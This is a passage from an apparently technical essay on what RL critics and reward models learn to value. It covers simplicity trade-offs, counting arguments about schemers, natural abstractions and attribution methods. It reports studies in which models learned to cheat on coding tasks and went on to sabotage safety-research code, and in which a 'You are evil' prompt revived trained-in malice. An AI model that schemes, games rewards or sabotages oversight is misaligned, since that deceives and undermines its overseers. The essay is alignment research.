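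A critic's features also limit how many distinctions it can make. The last layer of a typical critic computes a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers extract from the situation. The rank of this representation is the number of independent directions in which the features vary. If truth and belief always vary together in the features, no choice of final weights can score them differently, so the critic has to give an unpopular truth the same score as a popular falsehood.

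Aviral Kumar and colleagues found in 2021 that the effective rank, which ignores directions with almost no variation, often falls as a critic keeps training on its own estimates, and that performance often falls with it. In 2022, Caglar Gulcehre and colleagues studied systems that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience. They found that the link between rank and performance held in a restricted range of training settings but disappeared when they varied those settings more widely. A falling rank is therefore a reason to check whether a critic can still separate two features, but it isn't enough to predict that the critic can't.

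The discount rate also matters. In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022), Zhang, Laroche and colleagues trained simulated robots with PPO and varied the critic's γ between 0.95 and 1. They measured success by undiscounted total reward, for which γ = 1 is correct in theory, but a lower value always did best.

Discounting helps partly because it reduces noise, but Zhang and colleagues found evidence of another reason. They switched the critic to temporal-difference learning. At each step they reset the simulator, tried extra actions from the same state, and included the critic's estimates for the resulting states in its training target. More samples should reduce noise, but the critic never trained on those extra states, so its estimates for them depended on how well it generalised. With γ = 0.99 the extra samples did almost no harm. With γ = 1 they made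 performance significantly worse in four of six tasks, which suggests that the critic generalised worse when it had to predict further ahead. The robots' performance is only indirect evidence about the critic, and controlling robots is very different from holding a conversation. Still, raising γ so that a chatbot considers the whole conversation may also make its critic's scores less reliable in new situations.

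The findings about critics learning from their own estimates apply only weakly to the standard version of PPO that Zhang and colleagues used, because its critic trains almost entirely on complete returns. They are more relevant to critics that rely heavily on temporal-difference learning.

### How much accuracy simplicity can outweigh

To compare ease of learning with accuracy, we need to put both on one scale. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, provides an approximation. It gives each candidate a total cost

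F = nL + λ ln n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss per example, and λ (lambda, unrelated to the setting in PPO) is the candidate's effective complexity. The candidate with the lowest F is the most probable after training.

The formula is the product of two factors. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every setting of the weights and multiplies it by the probability that setting gives the data. A loss of L on each of n examples makes the first factor e^(−nL). The second factor is the share of weight settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the candidate's best loss, since smaller differences can't be detected with n examples. This share shrinks like (1/n)^λ. The product is e^(−nL) × n^(−λ), and F is minus its logarithm.

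A candidate has a low λ if its weights can vary in many directions without changing what it computes. In a model where every weight matters separately, λ is half the number of weights. Neural networks are very redundant, so their λ is usually much lower.

The honesty critic's squared error was 0.20 with 50 rater mistakes in 1,000 and 0.02 with 5. If we model each rating as the critic's score plus Gaussian noise with a variance of 1, the loss is half the squared error plus a constant that is the same for every candidate. Ignoring that constant, a squared error of 0.20 gives L = 0.10. The rater-belief critic has L = 0, so the honesty critic is preferred only if its λ is lower by more than nL/ln n.

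| Ratings (n) | Honesty's squared error | How much lower honesty's λ must be |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 14.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 1.45 |
| 100,000 | 0.20 | 869 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 87 |

Nobody has measured λ for either candidate. Skade judged the two comparisons about equally complex. If that is roughly right, a difference of 1.45 is quite possible, but one of 869 is very unlikely. Simplicity therefore matters mainly when the candidates are nearly tied. With more ratings of the same quality, the more accurate candidate moves clearly ahead.

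If two candidates have exactly the same loss, nL cancels and only λ matters, however many ratings there are. A candidate whose λ is lower by 1 is then n times as probable as the other. Honesty and the rater's belief tie exactly on questions where the raters make no mistakes. The rater's belief and the recorded number nearly tie even on the full set of answers. When a software fault reversed two ratings in 1,000, the rater-belief critic's squared error was 0.008, so it is the more probable candidate if its λ is lower by more than about 0.58, and a difference in simplicity could easily be that large.

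The thresholds also depend on the assumed noise. With a variance of 0.1 instead of 1, each mistake counts ten times as much, and the 14.5 in the table becomes 145.

Marty and colleagues derive a similar trade-off from data compression. They suppose that a learner minimises the number of bits needed to describe its model, plus N times the extra bits needed per example because the model predicts imperfectly, where N is the number of training examples. For any given model, the first term is fixed and the second grows with N. The learner should therefore start with a model that is inaccurate but short to describe, and move to longer, more accurate ones as N increases.

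Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, which a network had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape determined the answer, and its colour was an easier but less reliable clue. Each image also had a small watermark, and the set of watermark patterns differed between groups of images. A network that memorised the patterns could identify an image's group and predict its label more accurately, but this would fail on a new group. The theory predicts that networks switch from colour to shape when they have enough data, and from shape to watermarks when memorising the patterns becomes worthwhile. Marty and colleagues report that the networks' choice of features followed this sequence.

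The chatbot's critic could go through a similar sequence, with surface features replacing colour, honesty replacing shape and the rater's belief replacing the watermark. Suppose a critic that values surface features has a squared error of 0.60 and a λ of 5, one that values honesty has 0.20 and 20, and one that values the rater's belief has 0 and 40. By Watanabe's formula, the chatbot's critic would value surface features up to about 460 ratings, honesty from there to about 1,460, and the rater's belief after that. If raters made a tenth as many mistakes, the switch from honesty to the rater's belief would come at about 19,800 ratings.

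Those values of λ are invented, and the result depends on the assumption that the rater's belief is harder to learn than honesty. If the two are equally hard, no number of ratings will lead the critic to learn honesty instead of the rater's belief. Designers who limit the number of ratings in the hope of stopping at honesty are relying on honesty being easier to learn.

Watanabe's formula describes Bayesian learning, which considers every setting of the weights, whereas gradient descent follows a single path through them. The comparison by Mingard's group suggests that the two often favour the same functions, at least in the networks they tested, and the digit experiment also suggests this. But gradient descent can stay with a worse candidate for a long time if no small change to the weights improves it. The formula also assumes a large, fixed set of independent examples, but a critic's examples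 change whenever the actor's behaviour changes, and in temporal-difference learning its targets change too. For reinforcement learning, the table is therefore at best a rough guide to how large a difference in simplicity would have to be.

### Counting the unwanted functions

A more pessimistic argument is that training will probably produce an unwanted function, because a vast number of functions fit the training rewards, including ones nobody has thought to list, and almost all of them do something unwanted elsewhere. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* discusses a version about schemers. A schemer can have almost any goal and still earn high reward, because it behaves well in training to protect that goal. Other systems need a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, so there are more possible schemers than non-schemers that do so.

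Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. They cite an experiment in which a network learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions agree with the training problems. The fraction that also get more than half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Yet the network generalised. By deliberately rewarding failure on other examples, Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced networks that fit the training data and fail elsewhere, but ordinary training doesn't find such networks.

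Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour one. The answer then depends on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, an online post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning here until we specify how the chord is drawn. In the same way, the share of unwanted critics depends on whether we count functions, goals or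 settings of the weights.

Hubinger accepts that counting functions gives absurd results, but thinks Belrose and Pope refuted the wrong argument. He instead counts the programs that implement each function. Suppose every program has 100 bits. A function that needs 30 bits leaves 70 free, so 2⁷⁰ programs compute it. A function that needs 35 bits has 2⁶⁵. Simpler functions therefore have many more implementations, and the argument correctly predicts that learners generalise.

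The argument can still predict that a critic will learn an unwanted function. If the intended function needs 30 bits and 1,000 unwanted ones need 35 each, the unwanted functions together have about 31 times as many programs as the intended one. If the unwanted functions need 45 bits each, they have only about 3% as many. The prediction depends on how many unwanted functions are nearly as easy to learn as the intended one, and nobody knows that number for any realistic critic. Mingard and colleagues argued in 2025 that, in the networks they studied, the preference for simplicity just offsets the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. We therefore can't assume that either effect outweighs the other.

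Some critics of Hubinger's reply fairly objected that the argument is really about simplicity, and that facts about programs may not carry over to neural networks. But the general point still holds, because random weights show the same pattern as random programs.

Carlsmith replies that he never relied on the strict version of the counting argument, only on a looser one that he admits is not especially rigorous. In that version, there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious weight until somebody gives a reason to dismiss it. He compares this to guessing where a man called Bob had dinner in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Chinese is a sensible guess. If we then learn that Bob recently chose golf over films, in a city with far more cinemas than golf courses, we learn that counting failed once, but not much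 about where he eats.

Carlsmith would change his mind if somebody showed that whatever makes networks generalise also disfavours schemers. Belrose and Pope briefly offer a few arguments of this kind, including the point about smoothness. But their conclusion that spontaneous scheming has a probability of perhaps 0.1% is much stronger than their argument supports, because showing that a reason to expect scheming is bad doesn't show that scheming is unlikely.

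One commenter on their essay offered evidence from CoinRun, the video game mentioned earlier. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to go right instead of for the coin. When researchers moved the coin in just a couple of percent of the training levels, the problem went away. Countless strange rules would have fitted the new levels equally well, and the network didn't learn any of them. This is encouraging when designers know which two features to separate and can do so in training. But the chatbot's designers can separate what is true from what raters believe only on questions where they know better than the raters.

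Counting possible schemers is also a poor way to predict what a critic will learn, because a critic's scores have to predict the ratings. Unless the critic contains something that can plan, the functions to worry about are those that resemble the intended one on every question the raters can check, and there are far fewer of these than there are possible schemers.

### Whether the order of learning matters

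A network reaches its final function through many small changes, and an early change might determine what it learns later. Hubinger calls this path dependence. The comparisons above leave it out because they treat training as a choice among finished functions. If path dependence is low, similar training runs converge on much the same function, and a forecaster needs to know only the data and what kinds of function the network tends to learn. If it is high, the forecaster also has to work out which candidate forms first and how much each further step improves the network's predictions.

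Hubinger cites evidence for both. Tom McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of the language model BERT on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. All scored about 84% on ordinary test sentences. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on cases such as recognizing that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". In reinforcement learning, too, the same setup can succeed in one run and learn almost nothing in the next.

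Grokking, by contrast, suggests low path dependence. A network learning a kind of arithmetic may only memorise its examples for a long time, then find the exact rule. In that case the early stages made no difference to the result. The finding that gradient descent favours roughly the same functions as random sampling also suggests low path dependence. Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence but considers both low and high plausible.

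For critics, the evidence for high path dependence seems more relevant. The BERT copies agreed on familiar sentences but disagreed on unfamiliar ones, and a critic that varied in the same way would be hard to forecast. The ten reward models described earlier also disagreed after training on identical preferences. Reinforcement learning adds a source of variation that ordinary training lacks, because a critic's early scores influence what the actor tries, and therefore which situations the critic trains on next.

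High path dependence doesn't obviously help honesty. In the earlier calculation, the raters' 50 mistakes eventually erased even a full head start on truth, so honesty would also need protection from those ratings.

Designers can test how much the course of training affects what their own critic learns by training several critics from different starting weights and comparing their scores on questions that raters get wrong. If the critics agree, the data and the network's tendency to learn some candidates more easily than others probably determined the result. If they disagree, no forecast based on the ratings alone could have identified which candidate a given critic would learn.

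## Which concepts the critic builds its values from

The chatbot's critic takes the world model's internal state as input, so it can easily use anything the world model has already computed, but it has to compute the rest itself.

How strongly the world model represents a concept also affects how much the critic relies on it. On the easy questions, raters believe every true answer and rate it +1, and disbelieve every false one and rate it −1. Suppose the world model represents truth by an activation of +1 or −1 and the rater's belief by an activation of +3 or −3. Training moves each weight of a linear critic in proportion to its input, and the critic then multiplies the weight by that input to compute a score. If both weights start at 0, belief ends up with 3² = 9 times as much influence as truth, contributing 0.9 of the score against 0.1. If we swap the two activation sizes, truth contributes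 0.9 and belief 0.1. The critic then gives a true but disbelieved answer 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and a false but believed answer −0.8, even though truth and belief matched in every answer it was trained on. Mistaken ratings would eventually remove truth's advantage, but slowly if there were few of them.

The chatbot's world model learned by predicting what users say next. Users react to what they believe, so the model probably represents their beliefs very prominently. The truth affects what users say less directly, for example when a user follows bad advice and comes back to complain. A world model that also had to predict the results of experiments, or what a program will print, would probably represent truth more strongly.

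### Natural abstractions

All this assumes that the world model has something like our concept of truth. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many kinds of mind, including ours and the AIs we are likely to build, will come to describe the world with roughly the same high-level concepts. Skade's example is that an alien studying the Earth would probably notice that trees form a group, even if it drew the boundary a little differently.

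John Wentworth, the hypothesis's best-known proponent, describes abstraction in his slides as summarising the information in one chunk of the world that is relevant far away. A container of gas has an astronomical number of particles, but a few numbers, such as temperature, pressure and volume, capture nearly everything about its present state that helps predict its state much later. One objection is that pressure is a useful concept only to creatures who care about large-scale patterns, and not to someone who cares about a single particle. Defenders answer that collisions soon scramble the details, so even someone predicting that particle's later position could do little better than use the same few numbers. Sceptics reply that even in this textbook case physicists have to choose which details to ignore, and different observers could choose differently.

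According to *Abstractions are not Natural*, the hypothesis predicts agreement only when the systems have similar data and face similar pressures and constraints. People on a tropical island may never form the concept of snow, and a system with unlimited computing power could track every particle and do without summaries. The chatbot's world model meets the data condition fairly well, because it learned from conversations with people.

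Some evidence suggests that networks do converge. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues found that more capable vision models tended to agree more about which images resemble each other, and that better language models agreed more with vision models about which items are alike, though the agreement was far from complete. They called the idea that networks approach a common endpoint the Platonic representation hypothesis. Researchers who look inside language models have also found features that people recognise, often for specific people or places such as the Golden Gate Bridge, but they can't interpret many others. As Skade notes, this could mean that the methods are still poor, or that networks divide up the world differently.

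Bridges and trees are also easy cases. Skade suspects that love and laughter are harder to learn for a mind without the brain circuitry behind them, and that kindness, helpfulness and honour are fairly simple but less natural than they seem to us. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth gives about a 10–20% chance that Eliezer Yudkowsky is basically right in their disagreement about natural abstraction.

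Even complete convergence might not help much, because there may be too many natural concepts. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* answers a version of this objection about human values. It guesses that the most natural candidate is a compact summary of the values we would be happy for a powerful system to pursue, so the many alternatives needn't be a serious obstacle. For a critic trained on ratings, the objection seems stronger than this answer, because "what the rater believes" and "what the rater likes" are natural concepts too. Some defenders of the hypothesis add that natural concepts are well separated, with almost nothing in between. If so, a critic aimed roughly at honesty might end up with honesty itself rather than something close to it, but it could still end up with what the rater believes.

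### What a single number can teach

A commenter on Skade's essay pointed out that convergence applies mainly to the world model. Training corrects the world model against the environment, so the model tends to reflect the environment's structure. The critic is corrected only against the reward, which is a single number, while a camera image contains millions. The critic therefore has much less information from which to learn rich concepts of its own. The commenter saw this as part of a general pattern in which facts constrain beliefs much more tightly than they constrain values.

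Another commenter replied that a single number can carry a lot of information over a training run if a capable judge assigns it in a rich environment. Developers increasingly use language models to judge answers by whatever criteria the developers write down, which can be much more specific than "people preferred this one". *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a similar proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton, in which a neural network computes the reward from the system's interactions with its user and environment. The commenter thought this was a step in the right direction but not enough to justify optimism, since the rewards can only be as good as the judge.

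A rough calculation supports the reply. In the earlier set of 1,000 answers, 880 got +1 and 120 got −1. Each rating then carries at most

−0.88 log₂ 0.88 − 0.12 log₂ 0.12 ≈ 0.53 bits

so the whole set carries at most about 530 bits. This is tiny next to the information in a photograph, and nowhere near enough to build up a concept of honesty from nothing. But if the world model already represents a million different features, picking out one of them takes only log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20 bits. Real ratings are noisy and many features go along with one another, so the critic would need more than that, but 530 bits leaves plenty to spare.

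So the objection is right that the critic will probably borrow its concepts from the world model, and both commenters accept this. But the ratings can still contain enough information to choose between those concepts. In the 1,000 answers, 50 ratings distinguish truth from the rater's belief, which is easily enough, and all 50 favour belief. A better judge would change which concept the ratings pick out. The shortage of information becomes a real obstacle when the world model lacks the right concept, because the critic then has to build that concept from the scores.

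### The pointers problem

Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* explains why the ratings so easily pick out the wrong concept. People's values depend on latent variables, which are things they infer rather than observe directly. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country, but the pictures don't show it. The person therefore ranks that world about as highly as one without the genocide, despite caring a great deal about the difference.

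An AI trained on such rankings learns to optimise people's estimates of what they value. *The Pointers Problem Distilled* adds that nobody can collect some of the relevant data, such as another person's inner experience of happiness. The chatbot's raters constantly lack data of this kind. When a user asks how to comfort a grieving friend, the advice is good if the friend feels better, but the rater will never meet the friend, so they rate how comforting the advice sounds.

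Better information would help with that, but not with another part of the problem. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* separates several issues that readers tend to confuse. Wentworth's main concern is that the variables people care about may have no counterpart in the AI's picture of the world. A patient in 1500 might have asked a physician to restore the balance of the four humours. A modern doctor could know everything about the patient's body and still find nothing that corresponds to the request. The doctor would have to work out what the patient would want if they knew that humours don't exist. "To be healthy" is a sensible answer only because doctor and patient share so much else.

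For the chatbot, "helpful" might be like "tree", which has an obvious counterpart in the world model, or it might be more like the humours, which don't. There are also many questions that people don't think about until they have to decide them, and a rating can't point the critic to a view the rater hasn't formed.

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, missing counterparts should be fairly rare, and the designers mainly face the familiar problem of getting the critic to select honesty rather than the rater's belief.

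### When no human concept fits

The critic might also learn a mixture of many patterns that happen to predict the ratings, rather than a single concept. Skade thinks this is quite plausible, because a system may know our concepts well enough to predict what we say but do most of its reasoning in other concepts. If expressing "helpfulness" took a complicated combination of those other concepts, a simpler mixture of patterns could predict the ratings just as accurately. Skade guesses that helpfulness won't be extremely complex to express in an AI's concepts, which makes the worst version of this outcome less likely.

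A critic that has borrowed a human concept, even the wrong one, should make mistakes that people can describe in advance. One that values the rater's belief will err on questions where raters are wrong, and separately trained critics that borrowed the same concept will err on the same questions. A patchwork's mistakes should be harder to describe in advance. It could give very different scores to two drafts that any person would call equally honest, and two patchworks trained on the same ratings could rank those drafts differently. Correcting one of its mistakes might not fix similar ones, because no shared concept connects them.

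Existing reward models give some support to each picture. The models that generalised from preferring harmful advice to preferring harm in general seem to have learned a concept people would recognise, while the ten that disagreed after identical training look more like patchworks. Both results would make sense if the models learned a shared concept along with some quirks of their own.

The difference matters most when the system has many more options than it had in training. Skade guesses that an extremely capable system whose critic is a patchwork might fill the universe with something like text conversations that faintly resemble people solving problems together. Skade offers this only as an example of how strange the result could be. A patchwork might also be a flawed version of the intended values, so that some value is lost but not all of it. Skade thinks the outcome depends on the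 details.

### Starting from a language model

The chatbot's critic starts with random weights, but developers often make a language model's critic by copying a language model, or a reward model built from one, and training the copy to output a score. Such a critic can draw on human concepts from its first update, so it is less likely to build its values from a mix of alien ones. It also starts with leanings that the designers didn't choose.

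Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured those leanings in ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama. They gave each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded its score for every possible one-token answer. In 2025, Christian and several of the same colleagues had used this method on two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, and the one built on Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

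The 2026 study used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. It also used lists of words that psychologists had sorted into agency words, such as "success" and "skills", which concern individual achievement, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", which concern relationships. For the positive questions, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the negative questions. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers from the Gemma models included five communion words and no agency words, while those from the Llama models included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

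To find the source of the difference, Christian and colleagues examined the language models themselves. They found the same pattern in the probabilities that Gemma and Llama gave to these words, both before and after the companies tuned them to follow instructions. They also asked what reward would turn one language model into the other. In the idealised training described earlier, each answer's probability is multiplied by exp(β × score). If Gemma gives an answer probability p and Llama gives it q, the score that would turn Gemma into Llama is therefore proportional to log q − log p, plus a constant.

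Used directly, this formula gives extreme scores to junk. If p is one in a billion and q is one in a trillion, log q − log p is about −6.9, though neither model would ever give that answer. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the difference by the average of the two probabilities:

½(p + q)(log q − log p)

The junk answer's score is now almost exactly 0, while an answer with p = 0.5 and q = 0.1 gets −0.48. For a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, the highest-scoring answer out of more than 85,000 was "Freedom", and the lowest, apart from a formatting symbol, was "Love". "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models compared.

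They then trained their own reward models from these two starting points, with the same data and settings. With about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the two was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 preferences or more to largely remove it. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen models still differed from both after 100,000. Another team's reward models showed a striking gap after more than 630,000, but that team had used a method designed to preserve the language model's abilities, which may have preserved its leanings too. Christian and colleagues also cite Sonia Murthy and colleagues (2026), who tracked how language models trade off values during training on human feedback and found that differences between base models again narrowed without disappearing.

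These results fit the two-weight critic, which kept its starting difference between truth and belief however long it trained on questions where the two agreed. Most preferences between chatbot answers probably have little to do with whether freedom is better than love, so training on them does little to change the initial ranking. The results are less useful for predicting whether a critic would keep an initial leaning towards honesty, because mistaken ratings directly train against it. They also don't show how much of a scorer's behaviour follows human concepts, because the tests used mostly one-word answers and lists of words that people had sorted, and so would have missed a preference with no human name.

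### The same rewards under a different prompt

A pretrained model also understands what its instructions mean, and this can change what it learns from a reward. In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's production training, where cheating could earn reward. The model learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code for safety research. When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

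One plausible explanation is that the prompt changed which concepts fitted the rewards. If the instructions imply that cheating is wrong, a reward for cheating fits "break the rules when it's to your advantage", and a model trained on many descriptions of rule-breakers may infer the other traits of such a character. If the instructions allow cheating, the same reward also fits "do what the instructions allow", which gives no reason to sabotage anything. The experiment tested a whole model's behaviour, so it doesn't show what a separate critic would learn. But a critic that reads the prompt could draw the same distinction, provided it has a concept of permission.

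Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025) tested it with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers and receives no rewards. If some of the examples contain a fault, such as programs that pass the supplied test but fail on every other input, the researchers add a request for that fault to the training prompts and leave it out when people use the model. They expect the request that most reliably produces the fault before training to work best. This makes sense if training changes the model less when the prompt already makes it produce the fault.

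However, the unwanted behaviour doesn't necessarily go away. *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025) trained a model on examples of insecure code, which can make a model malicious in conversations unrelated to programming. During training, a prompt told the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant. Afterwards the model showed no such general malice by default, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought it back. "You write insecure code" also brought it back to some degree, and so, surprisingly, did a prompt about writing secure code. Training had made the malice depend on the prompt, but more prompts could trigger it than the one used in training.

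### Why people are a poor guide to honesty

Most people are reluctant to lie even when they are almost sure that nobody will find out. Skade thinks a critic trained on ratings wouldn't learn the same reluctance, and bases this view on a theory of the brain that draws on Steven Byrnes's work.

On this theory, one part of the brain does most of the learning and contains something like an actor, a world model and several critics. A separate part supplies the reward and can crudely detect the learning part's thoughts. Imagining that somebody we like is happy triggers a positive reward, and imagining that our friends disapprove of us triggers a negative one. The disapproval doesn't have to happen, and the reward seems to depend more on how much we think about it than on how likely it is.

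In an example with invented numbers, a lie gains someone 1 point and has a 1% chance of being discovered, which would lose them 10 points. The expected gain is 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.9, so a critic that predicted only these consequences would favour lying. If just imagining the discovery takes away another 2 points every time, the total is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 and the critic learns to avoid the lie. The chatbot has no such penalty, so it loses nothing when its rater doesn't notice a lie.

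People also tend to want to be honest people, whereas the honesty candidate only checks whether a message matches the world model's beliefs. Skade suggests that psychopaths have an extremely weak approval reward. They mostly don't seem to value social norms for their own sake, though they may follow them when useful. If this is right, a psychopath is a better guide than an ordinary person to what the chatbot's critic would learn about lying. Nobody currently knows how to give an AI a reward that works like human approval.

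The theory could be wrong about where the approval reward comes from. Seth Herd, who also models people's values as the outputs of a critic, looked for hard evidence that social approval is rewarding from birth and found none (*Human preferences as RL critic values*). People may learn to value approval because it tends to lead to other rewards. In that case, human honesty would come more from ordinary learning from consequences, which would make it a more encouraging precedent for the chatbot.

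## How to measure what a trained critic values

A trained critic returns a score for any input, so its designers can test it by giving it a situation and reading the score, without letting the system act. For example, they can find out how the chatbot's critic scores a plan to rewrite the ratings database without giving the chatbot access to that database. It is harder to work out which features of the situation produced the score.

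### Changing one feature at a time

The most direct test compares inputs that differ in a single feature. To find out whether the chatbot's critic values truth or the rater's belief, a tester needs questions on which raters are sometimes wrong but the tester knows the answer. Suppose the critic gives these invented scores:

| | Rater believes it | Rater disbelieves it |
|---|---|---|
| True | 9 | 2 |
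| False | 8 | 1 |

Making an answer true raises the critic's score for it by 1, and making it believable raises the score by 7, so this critic mostly values believability. A careful tester would also include questions whose answers the rater can't check, because the critic may favour true answers only when the rater can check them.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports a test like this on a critic trained with PPO to play CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level always went together, just as truth and belief did on the chatbot's easy questions.

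The researchers then compared the critic's average scores for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The scores were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

The evidence of a fault is that the scores at the end of the level stayed high when the coin was missing. A player there can expect little or no further reward, so an accurate critic would have scored the image much lower. High scores at the end would not have been enough to show a fault on their own, because even a critic that valued only the coin would give higher scores near the end of the training levels. The discount rate was 0.999, so a reward of 10 that is 100 steps away counts for only about 9.05, and a player with 100 steps to go may die on the way.

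This kind of test can miss effects too small to show up in the averages. The altered input may also be unlike anything in training, as an end wall without a coin was, so an odd score could come from the unfamiliar picture rather than a stable preference. Changing a single feature is also harder in text than in a game, because turning a true statement into a false one changes its wording, and perhaps its length and tone, which scorers respond to as well. The tester needs many pairs of answers in which these side effects differ, so that they roughly cancel out.

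### Tracing a score back to the input

A tester can vary only the features they have thought of. Attribution methods instead calculate how much each part of the input contributed to the score. The simplest method takes the gradient, which shows how much the score would change if a given pixel changed slightly.

When Langosco and colleagues did this for the CoinRun critic, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. But they often couldn't make sense of which pixels raised the score and which lowered it. For example, buzzsaws kill the player but sometimes seemed to raise the score. From these maps alone, they could conclude only that the wall appeared to matter more than the coin, and that the coin might still matter somewhat.

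Gradients can also miss a feature completely. Suppose a critic gives a score of 1 if it detects a coin, a wall or both:

score = min(coin + wall, 1)

where each input is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it isn't. When both are present, making the coin slightly fainter changes nothing, so the coin's gradient is 0, and so is the wall's. A method called integrated gradients avoids this by raising all the inputs together from 0 to their actual values and adding up the gradients along the way:

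credit for input i = aᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ(αa) dα

Here F is the scoring function, a is the list of inputs, and α runs from 0 to 1. In the example, the score rises until both inputs reach 0.5 and then stays at 1, so the coin and the wall each get a credit of 0.5. The credits always add up to the difference between the actual score and the score when every input is 0.

Deleting only the coin would leave this critic's score at 1, although the coin has half the credit. A tester who deleted the coin only at the end of levels could wrongly conclude that the critic ignores coins. Langosco and colleagues avoided this mistake by including images from earlier in the levels, where a visible coin would have raised such a critic's score.

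*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) had already applied integrated gradients to a hidden layer of another CoinRun critic and grouped the results into a few recurring patterns. Many of the patterns matched objects in the game, such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. Coins usually raised the critic's score, and enemies usually lowered it.

They also used the method to explain the critic's mistakes. They searched for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the critic's estimates had implied. In one, the critic mistook a curved yellow-brown shape next to a wall in the background for a coin, so its estimate of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step. In another, it mistook the player's own crouching figure for a buzzsaw, so its estimate dropped from 94% to 85%.

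To check these explanations, Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights to remove the pattern they had linked to buzzsaws. The player then died on buzzsaws in 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%, while other causes of failure hardly changed. This is much better evidence than a plausible picture. But when the researchers kept the original network and made the buzzsaws invisible, the player died on them in 32.20% of levels, so the edited network must still have had other ways of detecting them. The actor and the critic also shared the edited layer, so the test is more direct evidence of what the pattern detected than of how the critic used it.

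Coins and long walls both appeared at the end of every level, so attribution couldn't fully separate their effects. Hilton and colleagues give the example of a critic that should raise its estimate by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. It could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both combinations fit the training levels, for the same reason that weights of (5, 5) and (25, −15) both fit the chatbot's easy questions. So their finding that coins raised the score doesn't contradict the later finding that coins made no difference. The two studies also used different networks and slightly different versions of the game.

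Attribution works best on networks trained in varied environments. Hilton and colleagues trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged what share of each network's features made sense. The average was 20% for networks trained on 100 levels and about 84% for those trained on 100,000. These judgements were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues call their hypothesis that diversity produces interpretable features "highly unproven". If the hypothesis is right, attribution will be least useful for critics that learned narrow rules from too few kinds of situation, which are the ones that most need checking.

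Similar methods work on text. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) applied two of them, SHAP and LIME, to reward models. SHAP averages a word's effect on the score over many combinations of the other words, and LIME fits a simple model to the scores of many altered copies of the text. The best reward model reached 0.84 on a measure where random guessing gets 0.5. The models' scores depended mainly on language about safety, emotional support and reducing harm in context, and less on isolated keywords. Constructive guidance also scored higher than replies that passively validated harmful behaviour. These results are encouraging, but the methods trace the score only to the words, and a reply can use the language of constructive guidance and still give bad advice.

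### Testing which human concepts predict the score

A tester can also measure human concepts in many situations and find the combination that best predicts the critic's scores. Chess suits this method because players have named hundreds of concepts and programmers have written formulas for many of them. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) used formulas from the chess program Stockfish. AlphaZero had learned entirely by playing against itself, so it had learned any human concept in its scores independently.

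They fitted the equation

predicted score = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + ... + b)

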